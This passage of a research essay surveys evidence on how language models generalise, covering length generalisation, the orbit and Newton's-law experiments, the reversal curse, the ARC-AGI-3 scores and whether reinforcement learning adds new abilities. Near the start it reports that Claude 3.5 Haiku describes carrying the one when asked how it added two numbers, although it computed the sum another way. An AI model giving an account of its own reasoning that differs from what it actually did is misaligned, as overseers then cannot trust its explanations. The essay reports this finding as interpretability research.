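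The commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku also fits neither description neatly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how it adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the answer, while another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. The last-digit pathway also operates in different contexts, such as predicting a year in a list of references, so it is more general than a memorised sum. When a user asks how the model got the answer, however, its reply describes carrying the one. The model has learned to describe this rule but uses a different method when it answers immediately. Writing out the steps can lead it to apply the rule, so part of this failure lies in how the model uses what it has learned.

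### Which rules extend to longer inputs

Making a model larger does not reliably help it apply a rule to longer inputs. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Cem Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models of different sizes on short problems and found serious failures on longer ones at every size. The models did much better when the prompt contained examples with the steps written out.

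In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer tends to learn a rule that extends to longer inputs if a short program can solve the task at every length, using only operations that are easy for a transformer. The conjecture also requires training examples varied enough that no simpler shortcut fits them. Zhou and colleagues wrote the programs in RASP-L, a small programming language based on what attention and the other parts of a transformer do.

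Copying a list is an example. If all the items are different, the model can find the item it has just written in the original list and write the one after it. This short program works for a list of any length. But if items repeat, as in "A B A C", the item after A could be B or C, so the model has to keep track of its place. In a longer list, it reaches places it never had to deal with in training. As the conjecture predicts, small transformers extended copying to longer lists much better when all the items were different than when some repeated.

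Addition in the usual format is hard because the model writes the leftmost digit first. The answer to 4999 + 1 starts with a 5 and the answer to 4998 + 1 with a 4, so the first digit can depend on the last. If the model writes the answer backwards, it can work out each carry before the digit that depends on it. Zhou's team also labelled the digits so that the model could easily match those in the same place. With both changes, transformers could add longer numbers than those in their training data.

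Xinting Huang and colleagues (2024) turned part of this into a theorem in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They replaced real training with an idealised learner that receives the right answers for all inputs up to length n/2 and chooses the simplest transformer that fits them, by a particular measure of simplicity. If a suitable program in a related language, C-RASP, can express the task, then for large enough n the chosen transformer is right on all inputs up to length n. The theory also predicts that transformers will fail to generalise to longer inputs when copying lists with repeated items or deciding whether a list has an odd number of ones. Experiments with small transformers largely agreed with the theory. The theorem doesn't specify how large n must be, and real training may not choose the simplest solution.

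If this is right, failures on longer inputs depend more on how a task is presented to the network than on the network's size. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, Sean McLeish and colleagues (2024) gave each digit a signal marking its position in the number. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their best models added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. This fix is easy for addition, but nobody knows in advance which signals would help with ordinary text.

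### From orbits to forces

A model can extend a pattern perfectly and still not have learned the rule behind it. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton explained them by a force,

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also answers questions about falling apples and tides, which ellipses don't.

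In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 20 billion tokens of planetary positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find a law that matched its answers.

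For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple learning method the true positions, velocities and masses, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time. They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a separate set of heuristics for each task.

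The board game Othello gave a similar result. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always chose legal ones. After fine-tuning to reproduce the board, a network often got some of the pieces wrong, yet the legal moves on its faulty board were frequently the same as on the real one. It had apparently tracked only as much of the board as it needed to choose a legal move. Pre-training still helped with new questions. A transformer correctly identified which player had more pieces 96% of the time with pre-training and 75% without it.

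### Replies to the orbit experiment

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the fine-tuning destroyed what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the network, fitting only a linear formula to estimate the force from its internal activity. On 50 sets of unfamiliar solar systems, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and the network lost much of its information about speed and distance during fine-tuning.

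Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò's team tested a model that predicted simulated supernovae badly. Its energy estimates, when read out linearly, were off by 140% on average. After fine-tuning, the error fell to 18% because the model had learned the task during the test.

This weakens Vafa's result but doesn't show that the network had learned Newton's law. The linear readings of force were still wrong by about 25% on average, and the formula that best fit them contained 1/r² along with terms that aren't in Newton's law. Information can also be present in a network that doesn't use it, which is why Vafa's team preferred to test behaviour.

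Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tried to make a transformer learn the force by changing its inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to learn some patterns more easily than others. The first problem was that Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance without accurate distances.

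Scale helped with this problem, but inefficiently. In small experiments, ten times as many intervals required about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. Making the tokens' vectors longer than about eight numbers hardly helped. With 7,000 intervals, the gains from more data had shrunk markedly by 100 million tokens. Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers removed the problem. Small errors then built up quickly, so the team added random noise to the training inputs, which taught the network to correct them.

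The network now predicted orbits well, but by Kepler's method. When it could use 100 past positions, the shape of the ellipse was almost perfectly readable from its internal activity, and the force only roughly. The team then let it use only the last two positions, which are all Newton's method needs. If the planet was at r₋ one step ago and is at r now, moving in a straight line would take it to 2r − r₋, and gravity shifts it from there towards the sun by about GMΔt²/|r|², where M is the sun's mass and Δt is the length of the step. At distance 1, with GM = 1 and steps of 0.2, the shift is 0.04. With only two positions, the force became almost perfectly readable and the ellipse became less readable.

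A transformer can therefore learn something close to Newton's law, but the researchers chose to restrict its context because they already knew the law. The network with the longer context also predicted better, since fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for lower prediction error would favour Kepler's method here, and more computing power wouldn't change that. Kepler's method is also a rule, and it gives the right answer for any single planet orbiting a sun. Its weakness shows only on questions the training data didn't contain.

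Sometimes the data can't determine the law. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of an object moving in a circle of radius 1 at speed 1. Either gravity or a spring whose pull grows with distance could produce this motion. Both predict the same position at every moment, so even an endless recording can't distinguish them. Releasing the object from rest at radius 2 would distinguish them, because gravity would accelerate it at 1/4 and the spring at 2. More scale can't remove this limit for a model trained only on the circle, but a few observations of a different kind would. The orbits in Vafa's study had many shapes and sizes, so this limit doesn't explain why the network there failed.

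Tests on video models also suggest that the variety of the training data matters. *FoLaSim* (2026) tested four models on simulated mechanisms and found that they relied on similar-looking examples and didn't adjust when the physical law changed. In controlled training runs, predictions did respond to the law when the training data varied it while keeping the same kind of mechanism. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) is somewhat more positive. It reports that video models trained only to predict pixels learn to reproduce physical laws to varying degrees, and warns that a wrong video doesn't prove that the model hasn't learned the law.

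Vafa's team also gave a version of the force test to three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without identifying those ten values as forces, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law was certainly in these models' training data, so the difficulty was recognising that it applied. But the test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since.

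### Fractured representations

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) suggest why a network might give the right outputs without having learned anything reusable. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* compares small networks that each draw one picture by taking a point's coordinates and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the others by ordinary gradient descent, the method used in pre-training, to draw the same pictures.

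The two networks produced practically identical pictures but worked differently inside, which even a perfect score on every point of the picture wouldn't reveal. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth, and changing another could make an eye wink. In the trained network, changing single weights distorted the picture in ways that had little to do with its parts. Kumar's team calls such a representation fractured, because information about one feature is scattered across unconnected places in the network, and entangled, because each place also affects unrelated features.

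The team hypothesises that large models have the same defect and that it makes them worse at generalising, creating and learning new things. The experiments fall far short of showing this. Each network was trained on a single picture, which put little pressure on it to represent the mouth and eyes separately, whereas a language model is trained on the same ideas in millions of contexts. Nanda's network shows that gradient descent can also produce a tidy solution. A similar comparison for language models would need two models with nearly the same behaviour but very different training histories, which are much harder to obtain than two small networks that draw the same skull.

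## How far models generalise beyond what they were trained on

Ilya Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*) that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His example was a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user complains. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and said that a student who also does very well after practising for only 100 hours would probably have the better career. A few days later, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

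Models know far more than any person, so the claim that they generalise worse than people has to be about how well ability carries over to something new. The claim would be stronger if models that are good at a task failed after small changes that wouldn't trouble a person with the same skill. A model learning an unfamiliar task from no more experience than a person needs would count against it. Both tests require knowing what was unfamiliar to the model, which is hard to establish when it has trained on trillions of tokens. Sutskever himself concedes that a mistake may only mean that the training data covered that point thinly.

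It also matters what kind of novelty the model faces. Suppose it has learned to translate French into English and English into German.

- A French sentence it has never seen is a new sample of a familiar kind. Pre-training loss on unseen text mostly measures how well a model handles these.
- Translating French straight into German is a new combination of things it already knows.
- Translating a language that somebody invented last week, using only a grammar and a dictionary, is close to a new kind of task.

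### Facts that work in one direction

The best-known failure on new combinations is the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts always appeared with the name first, and others always with the description first. Given a description, the largest model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, and 0% of the time if the name had. In the second case, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

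Paraphrasing every fact 30 times didn't help the models recall facts in reverse order, and neither did adding other facts in both orders as examples. Increasing model size 500-fold, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, made no difference either.

Models probably fail to reverse a fact because of how each training step changes their weights. When the network predicts the film's title after seeing the name "Daphne Barrington", the update makes the name bring up the film. Answering the reverse question requires the film to bring up the name, and the sentence doesn't train this because the name comes before the title. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic" and offer this explanation only as a sketch. It fits research they cite on how transformers work internally, which suggests that networks store facts as one-way links from a cue to an answer.

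If the same sentence is in the prompt, the model can reverse it easily. The question comes after the whole sentence, so attention can find the film's title and retrieve the name beside it, whichever came first.

The same team found signs of the curse in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing personal information, so the team also tested Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, and found that they were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

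A model is sometimes right not to reverse a sentence. "Tom Cruise is an actor" doesn't imply that any given actor is Tom Cruise, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that a careless test may reward a model for reversing sentences it shouldn't. People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards. But Berglund's team knew of no case in which learning a fact in one direction didn't help a person at all to recall it in the other.

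### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares what a model can do with facts in its weights and with the same facts in its prompt. One experiment used Berglund's invented celebrities and the model Gemini 1.5 Flash. After fine-tuning on the facts, the model got almost none of the reversals right. When the researchers instead put the whole dataset in the prompt, it got nearly all of them right.

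Fine-tuning did better when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may be able to answer that an eagle is a bird because it has also learned that eagles have wings. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a large set of invented animals and objects. After fine-tuning alone, models answered some reversed questions correctly, though putting the facts in the prompt still worked better. Neither method helped much when the only fact given about a category was which larger category it belonged to.

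The paper also includes a small experiment on combining rules. The model had to transform mathematical expressions using an invented procedure resembling differentiation. It saw some combinations of the rules and was tested on others. Again, learning from the prompt worked better than fine-tuning, especially when there were few examples.

The later paper, *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), trained small transformers from scratch, so earlier training couldn't affect the result. The training data contained 20,000 invented facts and the reverse of 19,800 of them, which gave the models ample opportunity to learn that facts can be reversed. They could recall the other 200 facts in the original direction, and could reverse them when the facts were in the prompt. Without the facts in the prompt, they got almost none of the reversals right.

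The same gap appeared in tasks that had nothing to do with word order. One model learned codebooks that replaced each symbol with another. It could recite a codebook's full definition, but it couldn't encode a message using entries it had seen only in the definition. In another task, an agent learned to find 15 of the 20 objects in a maze. It passed the other five many times, yet it was poor at finding them when they became the goal. Psychologists showed in the 1920s and 1930s that rats do better. A rat that isn't thirsty ignores the water in a maze but goes straight to it when it later becomes thirsty. The paper's title refers to this ability to learn something before it is useful.

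The proposed remedy is to let the model look up documents from its training. When the team placed the relevant document in the prompt, mixed with irrelevant ones, the model did very well on both the reversals and the codebooks. It also improved in the mazes but remained far from perfect. The model used these documents well only if some of its training texts had contained a fact together with its reverse. The researchers also assumed perfect retrieval by always including a useful document in the prompt. In practice, a system has to find the right document among billions.

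### Teaching both directions

More text solves the reversal problem for famous facts, because people eventually state them in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that it persists for rarer facts even with trillions of tokens. This is because of Zipf's law, under which the thousandth most common item appears only about a thousandth as often as the most common one. They propose training on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping the words within names and other chosen phrases in their original order. This did far better on reversals than standard training with the same compute.

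Other remedies change only the training data. The 2025 fine-tuning study by Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training data in its prompt and write out reversals and other inferences, which were then added to the data. Fine-tuning on this expanded data worked about as well as putting the facts in the prompt. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a different data recipe to raise a billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversals from almost zero to 50%. The curse is therefore not built into left-to-right prediction, although some earlier research had suggested it was.

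Training a model to restore hidden words can help it reverse facts without necessarily teaching it that facts are reversible. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this kind of training in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. On facts about invented celebrities, BERT, a model that looks at text in both directions, got 86.4% of reversals right. A left-to-right model that saw a copy of each sentence with words missing before predicting the full sentence got 45%. Both models' accuracy fell to zero if the training never hid the name. The researchers also found that the two directions of a fact were about as far apart inside the network as unrelated facts, which suggests that each model had stored the fact twice. Their tests should have detected a simple link between the two copies, but could have missed a complicated one.

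When a fact appears in the training data in only one order, ordinary pre-training is limited by what that data supplies. Better data or a different training objective can partly remove this limit, but making the model larger did not in these experiments.

### Reworded problems and easy questions

A model may also fail on a new problem that looks familiar. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this by turning school mathematics problems into templates and filling in new names and numbers. The models of the time generally did worse when the numbers changed, and much worse when a problem contained an extra remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. The researchers took this as evidence that models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

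Changes like these cause the best current models little trouble. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four questions that require the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout. To get credit for a group, a model had to answer all four versions correctly every time. On the mathematical and rule-following groups, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3%, while the small model GPT-6 Luna scored 30%. Smaller models can therefore still have the weakness that *GSM-Symbolic* found, though the two papers used different questions.

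Models still sometimes answer the familiar version of a question instead of the one they were asked. This happened in 8% of the wrong answers across all models. For example, a model might give the textbook answer to a famous riddle even though the crucial condition had changed.

Kelly's team at Google asked each question six times and scored it by the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, would all be right. If five of the six are right, only 5 of the 15 possible selections avoid the wrong one, so the question scores one third. Multiplying the scores for the four questions in a group gives the chance of 16 right answers out of 16. A single mistake in 24 attempts therefore lowers a group's score from 100% to 33%.

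The top five models average 86% by this measure, although they answer 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. If mistakes fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The actual score is higher because each model's mistakes cluster on particular questions. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing others in the same group, so the mistakes don't cluster on particular skills. In one group about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, while the other three versions caused very few mistakes. The models evidently had the skill but couldn't apply it to every picture or wording.

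These results don't show that people are more reliable than models. Four people tried the original question in each group, without tools and only once rather than 16 times, and got 90.8% right, a lower score than the best models. The comparison is rough, because the team kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong and at least three of the four people had got right.

People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. An AI judge attributed 73% of the models' wrong answers to errors in visual perception, such as miscounting overlapping keys on a ring. *HumanSightBench* (2026) likewise found consistent weaknesses in models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

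Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. If a model has misread a picture, more reasoning based on that misreading is unlikely to correct it. Most of the failures in *Humanity's First Exam* are therefore poor evidence about what a model can learn from text.

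### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC puzzles test whether a model can learn a new task on the spot. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet reported in December 2024 that GPT-3 had scored 0% and GPT-4o 5%, despite the scaling in between. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, then scored 76%, or 88% with far more compute. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, scored 98.5% on the first set and 95% on a harder second one.

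The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games without instructions. The player has to explore, discover the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra's best result was 99.9%, or 62.7% under the organisers' standard conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the scores at different levels of reasoning effort, including these:

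| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap comes mainly from what the model retains between moves. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's settings also preserve the model's hidden reasoning and summarise the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect in July. Without these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every move, and in long games it also lost the record of its earliest moves. On the public games, the settings raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

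Memory may also explain the odd result at the bottom of the table, where Astra did better in the standard set-up with no hidden reasoning than with a little. Without hidden reasoning, it may have put more of its thinking into the notes, which it could keep.

Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which news reports often compared, come from different set-ups, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. In the standard set-up, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, says its own set-up raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from about 30% to 99.95%, although the two scores may not come from the same games.

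The set-ups test different abilities. A person who forgot everything but a few notes after each move would probably play badly too, so OpenAI's settings are the fairer test of whether the model can learn a game. ARC Prize replies that the standard set-up provides all the information a player needs, and that a general system should be able to decide what to write down. Astra scored 62.7%, so it is evidently much worse at deciding what to write down than at playing.

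With its memory intact, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level on 96% of levels. On average, it needed about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency, because a model might need much more trial and error to solve a game. This is the strongest evidence against Sutskever's claim, since the model worked out unfamiliar rules from less experience than people needed.

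The games are a narrow test, though. Their rules never change and involve no chance, and each has a definite goal. Developers also knew the format from 25 public games and could have trained their models on similar ones. Sutskever suspects this happens often, if only because researchers get ideas for training tasks from the tests they want to do well on. Nothing published shows whether it happened here. ARC Prize considers Astra's result real progress in generalisation but doesn't claim that the model is artificial general intelligence, which the organisation defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does.

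### What the unevenness means

These results may arise because broad training makes almost every task familiar. Patel suggested in the interview that pre-training gives a model the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice in every field. If so, a model could generalise poorly and still do nearly everything people ask of it, because it has seen something similar in training. Its failures would come from gaps in the training data, which developers can fill.

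Sutskever thinks the unevenness shows that something is missing. In his view, a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and wouldn't make some of the mistakes models make. Evolution may have prepared people to see and move, but mathematics and programming are too recent for it to have helped much. Since people learn those reliably too, he concludes that they must have a better way of learning than models do.

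Uneven performance alone is weak evidence about how far a model generalises, because what looks uneven depends on whose idea of an easy task is the standard. A model that proves theorems but miscounts keys seems strange to people, but people who count keys correctly and fail at simple deductions would also seem strange if judged by what models find easy.

The reversal experiments are better evidence because they control exactly what the model has seen. They show that a network can store a fact and have the skill needed to use it, yet fail to apply the skill to the fact. Together with the ARC results, they suggest a narrower version of Sutskever's claim: current models can generalise very well from information in their prompt, at least in small, orderly settings, but much less well from what they stored in their weights during training. People, by contrast, can usually use a fact they learned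 days earlier in a new way without rereading it.

Most of this evidence reveals little about pre-training alone, because the models also had later training. OpenAI attributes Astra to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and Kelly and colleagues also studied finished commercial systems. Later training may explain much of these models' success and some of their failures, since Sutskever suspects that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The "Base LLMs" label on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* doesn't isolate pre-training either, because it refers to general-purpose models that answer without extended reasoning, and these may still have had post-training.

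The clearest evidence about pre-training comes from the Llama-1 base models and from the small networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained from scratch. Both could use facts much better in one direction than in the other. But the Llama-1 models are old, and the networks trained from scratch are tiny. A direct test would be to give new puzzles to base models of very different sizes, all trained with the same recipe, with examples in the prompt to learn from.

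## Whether reinforcement learning and longer reasoning remove the limits

Finished models are trained with reinforcement learning (RL) after pre-training, and the strongest ones reason at length before they answer. RL and longer reasoning might only bring out abilities that the base model already had but rarely showed. Pre-training would then still limit what a finished model can do, and many failures of base models would be failures to use abilities they already have. RL and longer reasoning might instead create abilities that the base model lacked, which would let a finished model go beyond the limits of pre-training.

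One attempt at each problem can't settle this. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time and a model that never solves it will usually both fail if they try once. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a probability p = 1% of solving a problem on each try, its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256 is 92%. If RL then raises p to 50%, the model looks much more capable, although it could already solve the problem given enough tries.

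### Base models with hundreds of attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The base models' prompts contained no worked examples, which normally help such models.

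RL can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve all ten. After RL, it solves six of them 70% of the time and the other four never. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) has risen from 5% to 42%, but the share of problems it solves within 256 attempts (pass@256) has fallen from nearly 100% to 60%. Yue's team saw this pattern in one training run, where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. A likely reason is that RL makes rewarded approaches more probable, which makes other approaches less probable.

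The team concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions that their base models could already find. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Even if the team is right, RL is very useful in practice, because without it somebody has to recognise the right answer among 256 from the base model. A test program can do that for code, but a patient asking about a symptom can't.

Distillation, in which a model learns from text written by a stronger one, did expand what a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation usually uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, so the small model had been limited by a lack of suitable text rather than by the pre-training objective.

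### Lucky guesses and rare successes

Pass@k can overstate a model's ability when answers are easy to guess. On a question with four options, random guessing finds the right one within 16 attempts 99% of the time. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A model that can rule out most of those numbers needs far fewer guesses for the same chance of success.

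To guard against guessing, Yue's team removed multiple-choice questions from the picture tests and used programming tasks that required code to pass a set of tests, which is nearly impossible by luck. They also read the models' reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the result on these problems, although the sample is small.

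It is harder to decide how rare a success can be and still count as an ability. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and a base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its accuracy to 97% per step, it will solve the problem 54% of the time. The base model could already do every step, so one could say that RL only brought out an existing ability. But in practice nobody would have seen the base model solve the problem. With enough attempts, even random tokens would eventually spell out a solution, so Yue and colleagues stopped at a practical number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

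### Longer training and combined skills

Yue's team left open whether much more RL would change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed no matter how many attempts it made. The gains tended to be largest where the starting model was weakest, and pass@k did not improve on some mathematics tests.

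Other researchers have tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model functions that change strings of letters. For example, f might reverse a string, turning "cat" into "tac", and g might double each letter, turning "tac" into "ttaacc". The model first learned each function separately. RL on pairs of functions then taught it to apply pairs it had never seen together, and the skill extended to chains of three or more. The skill also carried over to a different task for which the model had learned only the separate skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

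Yuan and colleagues also argue that earlier pass@k comparisons were misleading because the base model already did well on the tasks they used when given many attempts. RL has little room to extend coverage on such tasks.

The effect of RL depends heavily on the tasks the model practises. Yuan's team found that RL on single functions didn't teach the model to combine them, and *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result for mathematics. Models in that study often exceeded 69% accuracy on two separate skills after RL, but usually failed when a problem needed both. In most cases, accuracy stayed near zero when a problem needed a new kind of strategy. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead trained models on pairs of problems in which the answer to one was an input to the other. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after ordinary RL. *Compositional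 Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks can also improve the separate skills.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with Yuan's. Its models had to solve chains of small algebra problems. When supervised training included two-part chains, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the models could do each part separately.

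### Problems that are hard but not hopeless

These results conflict less once we consider that RL needs successful attempts to reinforce. Yue's team sampled eight attempts per problem in its own training runs. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight attempts succeeds. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, that chance falls to 0.8%, so training almost never has a success to reinforce. A model that nearly always solves a problem also has little left to learn from it.

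In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this with small models whose entire training data they controlled. They generated arithmetic word problems, such as ones about animals in several zoos, and pre-trained a 100-million-parameter model on problems that took 2 to 10 operations. They then trained it with RL on problems of different lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

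On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as in Yue's experiments. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42%, but only when the model was trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. This training also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model could hardly ever solve. RL on problems far beyond the base model's range did not produce such gains.

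This suggests that a base model limits a single round of RL more than it limits repeated rounds. Once RL has made 12-operation problems routine, the model may start to solve some 16-operation problems, which can then serve as training material. Zhang and colleagues recommend updating the training problems in this way as the model improves.

RL still needs pre-training to supply a starting point. In another experiment, the models learned long problems in one setting, such as a zoo, but saw only two-operation problems in a second, such as a school. If the second setting made up 0.1% of the pre-training data or less, later RL failed to transfer the skill to it. At 1%, the transfer worked even for problems of 20 operations. A small amount of relevant text can therefore determine whether RL succeeds, which may be one reason *Select and Improve* and Yuan's team got different results.

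*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar experiment, using puzzles in which a model rewrites rows of symbols by fixed rules. After RL, the model solved new puzzles that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Simply fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts helped at first and then stopped helping. The researchers knew exactly what the pre-training data contained, so hidden examples can't explain the improvement.

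Even when RL produces real gains, they can be uneven. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 3, 5 and 7 can make 60 as (2 + 3) × (5 + 7) or 76 as 2 × (3 + (5 × 7)). RL improved models' performance on problems with more numbers than they had trained on and on expressions with new structures. The models learned balanced expressions like the one for 60 first, and remained weak on expressions like the one for 76, whose complicated part comes last, possibly because a model writing from left to right has to commit to "2 ×" before it has worked out the rest. Pass@k would not reveal this weakness, because it only measures whether at least one attempt reached the target.

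The models in these controlled experiments are all small, and their tasks have simple rules. The experiments show that RL can produce abilities that a base model practically lacks, but they can't show how much of a commercial model's ability arose this way.

### Better scores at the same loss

The best available comparison of commercial models holds pre-training loss roughly constant. At nearly the same loss, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's capability index, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to RL. The effect is smaller for Anthropic's own models. According to Kaplan's figures, as relayed in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

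Ivanov estimated the size of this effect in open models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and its release date:

score = a − b × loss + c × date,

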